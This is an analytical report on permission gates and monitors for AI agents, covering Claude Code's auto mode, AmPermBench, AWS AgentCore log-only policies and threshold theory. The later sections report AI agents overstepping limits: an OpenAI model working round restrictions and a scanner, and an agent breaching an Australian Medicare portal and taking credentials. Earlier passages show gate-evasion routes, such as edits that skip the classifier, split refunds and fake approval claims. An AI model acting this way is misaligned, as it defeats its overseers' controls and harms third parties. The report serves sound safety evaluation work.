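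The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads, so the gate may do somewhat worse on new cases.

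In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" covers work on a proposed code change but doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The team tried rewording the prompt to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

The 1,000 synthetic leaks allow a more precise estimate, but only for the kinds of leaks Anthropic generated. These include attempts, many of them disguised, to send sensitive data to outside addresses and to push code to untrusted repositories.

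Whether the second stage is worth its extra misses depends on how often checked actions are harmful, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and adds about 0.1 misses per 10,000 actions. It is then worthwhile unless a miss is more than roughly 7,800 times as bad as a false block. At 30 seconds per retry, 7,800 false blocks take up 65 hours. Saving that time seems worth losing a test branch, but it's doubtful whether it's worth losing a production database. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

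### Labels from approvals and denials

The 52 overeager actions came from sessions where an employee denied the action or a later check flagged it. A harmful action that an employee approved and no later check flagged couldn't enter the set. Such cases may be common. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%.

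An invented example shows how this can distort the miss rate. Suppose employees' sessions contain 100 obvious harmful actions and 100 subtle ones. People deny, or later checks flag, 50 of the obvious actions but only 10 of the subtle ones, because users approve the rest by habit. The gate misses 10% of the obvious actions and 50% of the subtle ones, and these rates are the same for actions that were denied or flagged and for those that weren't.

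| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Missed by the gate | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Harmful actions in the test set | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Test cases missed by the gate | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The true miss rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, but the test set gives 10 out of 60, or 17%. Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't correct this. Statistical corrections for this problem, known as selective labels, exist when the operator knows how likely each item was to receive a label, but nobody knows how likely a tired programmer was to deny a particular command.

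The 17% figure could instead be too pessimistic. A user may deny an action because they know the branch belongs to a colleague, which the classifier can't tell from the command. If employees mostly denied actions for reasons like this, the test set would be harder than the full range of harmful actions.

A study that Anthropic published in August suggests that the optimistic distortion is more likely. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task in a purpose-built environment. They knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the gate. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

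| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the gate caught 89%. If Anthropic had built a test set only from the commands that testers rejected, the gate would have missed six of 143, or 4.2%, compared with 11% of all the commands. People tended to overlook the same commands as the gate, so the ones they rejected were easier for the gate to catch. Some of the 52 overeager actions came from later flags, which may have reduced this bias, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

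The overlap also limits how much a human reviewer can add as a second check. Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the gate blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding reviewers as inattentive as the testers would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

The study is also the best evidence that people approve by habit. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The approval rates of 93% and 97% are weaker evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. But users can reject a plan because it's badly designed, so the lower rejection rate for permission requests doesn't necessarily mean they aren't paying attention.

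Working programmers may be more careful than the testers, who had no code or data of their own at risk, or less careful, since nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers received. If there were only a few, the gate's 89% depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The study gives no false-block rate for the gate or the testers. It fairly compares the gate with habitual clicking, but it doesn't show how the gate compares with someone who reads each command.

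### From internal use to the default

Anthropic's staff used auto mode heavily before it became the default for customers. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in August that he and his team had used only auto mode for many months, according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*. The March release was a research preview for customers on the Team plan, and Enterprise and API customers were due to get it within days. Users had to switch it on, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments.

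Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Hall's 9to5Mac article *PSA* (2026). People who had chosen another mode could keep it, and Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code made auto mode the starting mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The published tests cover only Claude Code, and the gate may have to judge quite different actions in other apps.

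Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers, after which new sessions start in manual mode. Administrators can also disable it for their whole company.

The gate changed considerably during the rollout, so the March error rates describe an older version. By September it ran on Claude Sonnet 5, had dozens of new rules, and received information it hadn't had in March, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. The August post gives new miss rates for several kinds of attack but no new false positive rate.

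Making auto mode the default also removes much of the evidence used to test it. In March, Anthropic planned to keep adding to its set of real overeager actions. Users who no longer see routine prompts can't deny them, so new cases have to come mainly from later flags and complaints. Users can still approve a blocked action themselves and retry it, which helps identify false positives but not misses. A company in this position could keep showing prompts for a small random share of actions, or pay reviewers to read a random sample of the actions the gate allowed. Reviewers who aren't in the middle of their own project would probably check actions more carefully than users do.

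### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 corresponds to harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action at least this harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

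These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how the pipeline selects sessions as well as on how safe each mode is. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flags 1,000 manual ones, of which 63 contain serious unrequested harm. If it also flags 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 of them contain such harm. But if it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, 63 of them do, and the two modes are equally harmful per session. The pipeline might well flag the modes at different rates, for example if it flags blocked attempts that caused no harm. Anthropic doesn't publish the flag rate for either mode or the number of sessions, so outsiders can't correct for this or calculate a confidence interval.

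The data comes only from accounts that opted in to sharing it. Companies with confidential code or sensitive production systems may be less likely to opt in, and the worst accidents could happen in their sessions. Users in the included accounts also chose their own mode. Some may approve commands by hand because their work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

Session length probably counts against auto mode in this comparison. Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default, according to Vorwerck, so an auto mode session may contain many more actions and more chances for harm, and a comparison per action could favour auto mode more strongly. But a grader that shares the classifier's blind spots would overlook some of the harm that the gate let through. On balance, the comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much worse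 than typical manual use, but the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 shouldn't be read as the reduction in risk.

Anthropic also commissioned attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to improve the gate. On the attacks Apollo held back, the improved gate caught about half of those the old gate had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old gate had caught. Across the shared and held-back attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-back results are good evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks of the same kind. Anthropic has not published how many harmless actions the stricter gate blocks.

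A second test is less informative about the gate. Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each in which a web page or other content contained hostile instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. The gate had almost nothing to stop because the models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves.

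### AmPermBench: ambiguous tasks and unchecked edits

An independent test from April produced very different error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with auto mode on. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four routine software operations tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. Each task includes targets that are outside the request but have names similar to those within it. For example, a user might ask Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a job for ticket 4819 is listed next to it. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many targets they could cover, and whether a mistake would affect a test or a production system.

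Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something. A rule fixed in advance determined which targets each request authorised, and a model compared every action with that rule. A person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44. Such labels avoid the problem with the 52 overeager actions, because an action can count as harmful even if a user would have approved it. The results split as follows:

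| Actions | Harmful | Missed | Harmless | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The unchecked edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Each test environment stored the state of its jobs, services or files in a data file inside the project folder. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it often edited the data file instead. Claude Code allows such edits without running the classifier, so the gate could not block them. In the file-deletion tasks, 49 of the 78 misses happened this way.

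The severity of this gap depends on what the project folder contains. In an ordinary software project, an edit to the code does nothing until someone runs or releases it, and the user can undo it. In a folder whose files control live systems, a single edit can take effect at once. The benchmark probably overstates how often agents encounter the second case, since it combined missing commands with editable state files. But the gap persists, because edits inside the working directory still skip the classifier, according to Anthropic, except for those to a small set of protected paths. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used auto mode as a baseline with a different classifier model, describes the same exemption in version 2.1.288.

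Even if Claude Code had stopped all 51 harmful edits, the gate would still have missed 64 of 142 harmful actions, or 45%. The classifier checked the commands behind these remaining misses but let them through, mainly because of the deliberately ambiguous tasks. A command to cancel one job looks routine, and the classifier can't read the list that would show the job belongs to somebody else. In Anthropic's recorded cases, the agent more often did something recognisably drastic, and the usual mistake was to see consent where there was none.

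The same ambiguity also raises false positives. Users sometimes want a production service restarted, but the command looks the same when they don't. For requests that concerned production or other shared systems, the gate blocked 34.8% of harmless actions, compared with 9.2% for low-risk requests. It still missed 74.7% of the harmful actions in the shared-system requests. Service restarts contributed 13 of the 22 false positives, and Ji and colleagues note that Claude retried blocked commands, with each retry counted again. With so few harmless actions, a few repeated blocks can raise the rate by several points.

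Ji and colleagues say their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads differ. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected cases, and nobody knows how well those represent traffic. An operator with some idea of its own mix can combine the two figures. If a fifth of harmful actions resembled those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled the 52 cases, the gate would miss about 30%. A low overall false positive rate could also hide a much higher one for the few programmers who run production systems, as with chemists' questions in general chat. An operator could check this by replaying the gate separately on those programmers' recorded commands.

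The gate's overall benefit in the benchmark was small. Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 38 when the same model ran without permission checks. Each configuration ran each task only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance. With auto mode on, five more service restarts and one fewer file deletion ended safely, while the totals for the other two chores didn't change.

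Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the benchmark, and its August post doesn't mention it. According to Anthropic, the gate now blocks changes on a shared computing cluster that go beyond the resource the user named, and deletions of certain resources that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name. These later rules might catch some of the cancelled jobs and deleted files that the April version missed, but they wouldn't affect the edits that skip the classifier.

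## Log-only policies for AI agents: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running AI agents, offers a gate that companies can put between an agent and its tools however they built the agent, whereas auto mode is part of Anthropic's own apps. The agent sends each tool call, such as a request to issue a refund, to a gateway. A policy engine checks the call against the company's rules, and the gateway then forwards or refuses it. The gate has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises consistent enforcement because the gate runs outside the agent's code. This covers only calls that go through the gateway, so an agent with another route to the same tool could avoid the check.

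Companies can write the rules, which AWS calls policies, in a language named Cedar or describe them in plain English for automatic translation. One example policy from AWS lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500. The engine denies any call that a policy forbids or that no policy permits. A policy can also use a classifier, for example to forbid messages that score above 0.7 for violent content.

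### Two switches

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings that can each be set to LOG_ONLY. The first applies to the whole policy engine through its connection to a gateway. The gateway carries out the engine's decisions in ENFORCE mode, but in LOG_ONLY mode it only records them and lets every call through. The second applies to a single policy, which can be ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. The engine evaluates a LOG_ONLY policy on every call but leaves it out of the decision.

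Suppose a company already permits its agent to issue refunds of any size, and adds a policy that forbids refunds of $500 or more. The agent then requests a refund of $800:

| Engine | New policy | The refund | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE | ACTIVE | Refused | Decision: deny |
| ENFORCE | LOG_ONLY | Goes through | Decision: allow. The new policy matched and would have changed this to deny |
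| LOG_ONLY | ACTIVE | Goes through | Decision: deny, not enforced |
| LOG_ONLY | LOG_ONLY | Goes through | Decision: allow, with the same note about the new policy |

Switching the engine to LOG_ONLY suspends enforcement of every policy, including those that already protect the company. To test one new policy on a live system, the operator should leave the engine enforcing and set only that policy to LOG_ONLY. Setting the whole engine to LOG_ONLY makes more sense before any enforcement has begun. It also shows which ordinary calls would fail because no policy permits them.

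For each LOG_ONLY policy, AWS counts the calls it matches and the calls whose decision it would have changed, which AWS calls decision flips. A LOG_ONLY policy that forbids a call adds no flip if an active policy already forbids that call. This avoids some of the double counting in AWS's web firewall, but two LOG_ONLY policies that forbid the same call still record one flip each, because the engine evaluates them separately. For a LOG_ONLY policy that permits calls, a flip is a call that the engine would newly allow.

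Flip counts can mislead an operator who wants to narrow an existing permission. If the company added a policy in LOG_ONLY mode that permits refunds below $500, it would see no flips, because the old policy already permits refunds of any size. The $800 refund would fail only after someone removed the old policy. Testing the limit as a prohibition, as in the table, shows the effect in advance.

For policies that use a classifier, AWS recommends starting with a threshold such as 0.7, collecting scores for days or weeks, and comparing them with labelled examples. An operator without labels can read samples from the high, middle and low score ranges. AWS describes the score metric in one place as covering matched policies and in another as covering every request, so it is unclear which scores the operator will see. If only matches produce scores, a test threshold of 0.7 would hide all lower scores.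 The operator can avoid this by starting with a threshold near zero, since a test policy blocks nothing.

### A six-step task with and without enforcement

AWS calls flips the main signal for promoting a policy to enforcement, and says a sustained count of zero means the policy "will not block current traffic". This is sound as long as the engine completed its evaluations, which AWS counts separately. Zero flips means the policy would have changed no decisions, so the agents would have received the same answers under enforcement and had no reason to act differently.

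After a flip, though, the rest of the session shows what the agent did with a result it would not have obtained under enforcement. Take an agent that has to refund a customer for a faulty $800 order. In log-only mode it finishes in six calls. With the policy active, it might try another route or give up:

| Call | Log-only | Enforced, agent tries another route | Enforced, agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
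| 1 | Look up the order | Look up the order | Look up the order |
| 2 | Check the payment | Check the payment | Check the payment |
| 3 | Refund $800 (would deny) | Refund $800 (denied) | Refund $800 (denied) |
| 4 | Mark the order as refunded | Refund $800 again (denied) | |
| 5 | Email the customer | Refund $400 | |
| 6 | Close the ticket | Refund $400 | |
| 7 | | Mark the order as refunded | |
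| 8 | | Email the customer | |
| 9 | | Close the ticket | |
| **Denials** | 1 of 6 calls, not enforced | 2 of 9 calls | 1 of 3 calls |
| **Money refunded** | $800 | $800 | $0 |

The log-only session contains one would-be denial, which suggests that the policy would have prevented an $800 refund. If the agent responds to enforcement by splitting the refund, the policy produces two denials but doesn't prevent the refund. If the agent stops instead, the policy prevents the refund, but the customer gets no email and the ticket stays open. A limit of three denials in a row, like auto mode's, wouldn't help because the agent successfully splits the refund after two.

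Log-only mode can also record more denials than enforcement would produce. Suppose a policy forbids agents from using spreadsheets outside the company. In log-only mode, an agent that creates such a spreadsheet and writes to it four times adds five would-be denials to the log. Under enforcement, the creation fails, so there is no spreadsheet to write to, and the agent may receive only one denial.

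A limit on the total refunded per order would stop the agent from splitting the refund. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* introduces such policies, which apply to sequences of actions. The log-only results of these policies depend even more on what happened earlier in the session. If the running total includes the $800 refund that log-only mode let through, every later refund on that order will also appear to exceed the limit.

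Log-only data can still give a good estimate of how many sessions would have at least one denial. Each session runs as it would under enforcement until its first flip, provided sessions don't affect one another through shared data. If 200 of 10,000 sessions contain a total of 500 flips, about 200 sessions would have a denial under enforcement. The total number of denials could be 200 if every agent stopped after its first denial, or several thousand if the agents kept retrying.

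To learn what happens after a denial, an operator has to enforce the policy somewhere. AWS lets an operator attach one policy engine to several gateways and set the mode for each connection. The operator should therefore be able to enforce at one gateway, observe at another, and send a random 5% of sessions to the enforcing one. The operator should assign whole sessions rather than single calls, because a denial affects the calls that follow it. The comparison should include completed tasks and harmful outcomes as well as denials.

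### When the error curve is fixed

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) sets out mathematically when past requests are enough to choose a threshold and when they aren't. In the simpler case, requests don't depend on the gate, each request either violates the rules or complies, and the gate decides before the action takes effect. The best trade-off between misses and false blocks is then a fixed curve.

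This follows from a theorem that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. For each request, the relevant ratio is the probability of seeing its features in a violating request divided by the probability of seeing them in a compliant one. If the gate blocks the requests with the highest ratios first and continues until it catches the required share of violations, no other rule that uses the same information can achieve the same miss rate with fewer false blocks. If a classifier's scores rise with this ratio, blocking every request above a score threshold gives the same result.

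In one of Ray's synthetic examples, the scores of compliant requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the scores of violating requests follow one centred on 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that misses 20% of violations blocks 4.9% of compliant requests. Reducing misses to 10% raises false blocks to 11.2%, and reducing them to 5% raises false blocks to 19.6%. An operator with labelled log-only data could measure this trade-off and choose a threshold accordingly.

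Errors on single requests also add up over an episode, meaning one complete run of a task. If each of H steps is a violation with probability q, and the gate independently misses a share β of violations, then

probability of at least one missed violation = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

If an episode has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of a violation, and the gate misses 10% of violations, 9.5% of episodes would contain at least one missed violation. This calculation is valid only if the steps are independent and the gate applies the same test at each one.

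Ray also gives a way to set a threshold that guarantees the share of unsafe episodes stays below δ. The operator ranks the scores of n known violations from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down, where H is the number of steps in an episode. If the position is below 1, the gate has to block everything. Avoiding this at a 5% limit takes at least 19 known violations for a single step and 399 for an episode of 20 steps. When Ray tried the method with half of a set of 35 violations, the gate had to block everything at the 5% limit with each of the 23 language models tested as judges.

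The guarantee holds only if violations in deployment are interchangeable with those in the calibration set, and an attacker can make them differ. Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the text the judges saw. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Attackers have little reason to try such wording while a gate is only observing, so scores may look better in log-only mode than after enforcement begins.

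### When blocking changes later requests

If a block changes what the agent does next, the operator has to evaluate the gate as a policy over whole episodes. Ray illustrates this with a model in which allowing an agent's first request ends the episode, while blocking it leads the agent to make a second. Of the first requests, 40% score high and 60% score low. Violations make up 80% of the high-scoring requests and 20% of the low-scoring ones, so without a gate 44% of episodes are unsafe.

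In log-only data, a gate that blocks only high-scoring requests appears to miss violations in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of episodes, all from low-scoring requests. Under enforcement, the agent tries again after each block. Its second request always scores low, but 60% of these retries are still violations, which makes another 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of episodes unsafe. The gate therefore reduces unsafe episodes from 44% to 36%, compared with the 12% estimated from the log.

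A gate that stores the first score can block fewer compliant requests. If at most 5% of episodes may be unsafe, the best such gate blocks an average of 0.55 compliant requests per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

This analysis assumes that the operator knows how the agent responds to a block, information that log-only data doesn't contain. Ray proves this with two hypothetical agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. For example, their first request might be a violation 10% of the time, with the classifier giving every request the same score. After a block, the first agent always makes a compliant request, while the second makes a violating one 10% of the time. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the initial request from both agents, and the next request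 from the second agent too. It makes 0.9 false blocks per episode with the first agent and 1.8 with the second, although their log-only records look the same.

The proof shows that no method works for every possible agent. An operator who knows that a particular agent always stops after a denial can still predict from its log how enforcement would affect it.

The cost formula for thresholds also needs a correction. Let D be the expected cost of what follows a block, minus the expected cost of what follows if the gate allows the request. Ray's rule for blocking then becomes

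p ≥ (C_false + D) / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block and D is zero, the threshold is about 0.1%, as before. If each block leads to later trouble as bad as ten false blocks, the threshold rises to 1.1%. If a block instead ends a series of attacks, D is negative and the threshold falls. D can differ from one step to the next, so the best threshold may change within an episode. Few operators know D precisely, but they can use the formula to tell which way to move the threshold when agents respond badly to blocks.

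### Running the same tasks with and without a gate

Ray also tested gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out office, banking and travel tasks while hostile instructions try to redirect it. An open model with 7 billion parameters acted as the agent. Either the same model or a smaller one with 3 billion parameters judged its tool calls. Each setting covered 949 episodes:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
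|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but only by blocking most of the agent's work. In 560 office episodes where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

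Good results on individual requests didn't guarantee a useful gate either. A third judge, with 9 billion parameters, distinguished hostile from legitimate banking instructions with an AUROC of 0.92. In complete episodes, its strictest setting blocked 35% of banking calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144. Some of this gap may exist because the AUROC test used written instructions instead of tool calls.

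Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared the results task by task. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 others succeeded only with it. For the 3-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 34 and five. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent. But at least seven outcomes changed between runs without any gate, since 45 attacks succeeded on these tasks in the original run and 38 in the repeat. All five attacks that succeeded only with the smaller judge could therefore be due to chance, as could some of the 22. Running each setting several times would help separate the gate's effect from this variation.

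Ray recommends that a report on a gate specify the gate's rules and the information it can rely on. The report should give the miss and false-block rates at the threshold in use, since an AUROC doesn't determine them. It should also describe the calibration data, explain why deployment data should resemble it, and estimate how far an attacker could lower the scores. It should state whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it, and compare results on the same tasks with and without the gate. If blocks change the agent's behaviour, the report should also include task success and total costs.

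A gate in log-only (shadow) mode blocks nothing, so it has no false blocks by construction, as Gupta (2026) points out in *ToolContractGate*. The informative count is how many safe requests the gate would have blocked. In Gupta's test of a gate for tool calls on 45 synthetic requests, ten of them safe, that count was also zero. Shadow mode gave the same verdicts as enforcement, but each test case was a separate request with no agent to react to a block, so the test did not show how an agent would behave after a denial.

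### A verifier that stayed advisory

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a rule-based checker that stayed in observe-only mode because of its results. In the system, a verifier reviews an agent's claim to have finished a task and accepts or withholds it. The checker ran alongside the verifier and only logged its own verdicts. Of 2,044 samples, it judged 1,526 safe and flagged 518, or 25%. Nguyen and Tran count two of the flags as correct, a precision of 0.39%.

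This calculation divides by all 518 flags, but most of them seem to have no known outcome. Only 1,548 samples had a final outcome to compare with the checker's verdict. If these included all 1,526 samples the checker judged safe, only 22 were flags. The paper's other counts allow at most 24. The checker agreed with the outcome in 1,526 samples, and no sample it judged safe turned out badly. If the two correct flags are among those agreements, the other 1,524 are safe verdicts, which leaves 24 flags with known outcomes.

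Two of the 24 flags with known outcomes were correct, a precision of about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 27%. The published 0.39% is a lower limit because it counts about 495 flags with unknown outcomes as false alarms. If all of those flags were correct, precision would be 96%. That is very unlikely, but the missing outcomes may not resemble the known ones. For example, people may abandon a task because something went wrong and never record a final result.

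Keeping the checker advisory still seems right. As a blocking gate, it would have stopped a quarter of all completion claims, and at least 20 of the flags with known outcomes were wrong. The zero failures in 1,526 are much weaker evidence that it misses little than they appear, because the data contained only two known bad claims. The checker also applies many of the same conditions as the verifier, so some of their agreement may reflect shared rules, and Nguyen and Tran had no stronger independent check on the outcomes.

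The data comes from one operator and is probably mostly synthetic. Nguyen and Tran break down a separate set of 1,801 events from the main verifier. Only 17 of the 1,801 came from production work, and a single burst of activity produced 1,762. The verifier withheld eight of the 17 production claims, whereas the other 1,784 events included one failure, in a planned drill, and one missing outcome. Because the base rates differ so much, precision on synthetic tasks is a poor guide to precision in production. Nguyen and Tran suggest deliberately sampling blocked production cases and having reviewers judge them without knowing the checker's verdict.

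### Permissions learned from observed runs

Some systems derive their rules from observed behaviour. In *Configure Execution Guardrails*, the marketing software company Optimizely describes one such system for agents on Opal, its AI platform. Opal builds a baseline from an agent's first 20 successful runs. During the next 30, it flags unusual runs but doesn't stop them. After that, it stops runs that deviate extremely from the baseline, unless the customer has switched off automatic stops.

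Twenty runs can miss a lot of ordinary behaviour. A harmless variation that occurs in one run in 50 has a 67% chance of not appearing in the first 20 runs, and a 36% chance of not appearing in the first 50. If it doesn't appear, Opal might stop it once enforcement begins. Harmful behaviour that appears in every run also becomes part of the baseline. If an agent sends customer data to an outside service from its first day and its runs otherwise succeed, Opal would treat this as normal.

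Customers can reject a run to remove it from the baseline, but somebody has to notice the problem first. New versions of an agent inherit the old baseline, which avoids another learning period but also preserves any bad behaviour in it.

The same risk is more explicit in SELinux, a Linux security system that denies programs any access its policy doesn't allow. Administrators can put the whole system, or one type of program, into permissive mode, which logs denials but allows the access. The audit2allow tool can then turn the logged denials into rules that allow the same access in future.

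In permissive mode, a program continues past its first denial, so the administrator can find most of the permissions it needs in one session. But the program may also do things that it could never have reached under enforcement, and audit2allow will propose permissions for those too. For example, if an attacker takes over a web server during observation and makes it read the file that stores password hashes, the log will contain a denial for that access, which audit2allow can turn into a permission. An administrator has to review every proposed rule because the tool has no information about whether the access was legitimate.

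SELinux's neverallow rules limit this danger by listing permissions that the policy must not contain. The software that builds the policy rejects any policy containing one of these permissions, if it checks the rules. For example, if a neverallow rule barred web servers from reading the password file, a policy that allowed this access would fail the check, no matter how often the access appeared in the log. Administrators can configure a system to skip the check when they install new policy modules, which removes this protection.

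In AgentCore, an active policy that forbids a call has a similar effect, because it overrides every policy that permits the call. A company that derives permissions from its logs can write such prohibitions first and keep them active while it tests everything else. If it sets the whole engine to LOG_ONLY, it suspends the prohibitions too, and the agent can do real harm during observation. Prohibitions cover only what somebody thought to forbid. A ban on refunds of $500 or more would not stop the company from deriving a permission for $400 refunds from its logs, and the agent could then issue two of them.

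## Monitoring without blocking: internal AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies use their newest agents internally before releasing them to customers, and also run them in training and tests. A monitor that reads the records of these sessions but can't stop the agent works like a gate in observe-only mode. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had acted on outside systems without permission, and that in some cases nobody at the company had noticed for months.

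### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use, then paused access because the model did things that pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

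In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only on Slack, but it also published them on GitHub as a proposed change to a public project. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented this, so a monitor that could pause the session would have had time to act. OpenAI quickly closed the proposal, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

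In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner and stated that this was its aim. OpenAI concludes that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve of the result, and that checking single actions isn't enough for such a model.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also made the sessions easier for users to inspect and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user set. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

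This monitor can pause the agent, but the post doesn't describe a check on each action before it runs or say how soon afterward the monitor reads it. A harmful action that finishes before the pause still has its effect. The pause prevents only what the agent would have done next, which can be a lot in a session that lasts for days.

The user also decides whether to continue, and a user who wants the task finished may approve it without looking carefully, as most testers did in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. Users may pay more attention to an occasional pause than to a routine prompt, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they override the monitor or how often they are right to do so.

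To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small number of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved and let it work through them again. Unlike a replay of recorded actions, this shows how the agent responds to a pause. The model may also behave differently by chance, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a session without trouble doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the misses were low severity, but it gives no counts or false positive rate. Somebody had already noticed the failures in these sessions, so the test can't show how well the monitor finds less conspicuous ones.

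One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. The damage such a command would usually do matters more in judging a gate than the damage it did in this case.

OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. This reverses the usual order of observing first and enforcing later. Starting strict probably works best with a small group of employees, who can explain a false alarm to the people adjusting the monitor. Several weeks after it began to restore access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention, though it could only count cases that the monitor or an employee noticed.

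### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. It didn't access individual patient records.

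Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs the site, 29 days after that, on 10 September. The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and they saw it about 36 hours after it arrived. They began verifying the reported vulnerability on 14 September.

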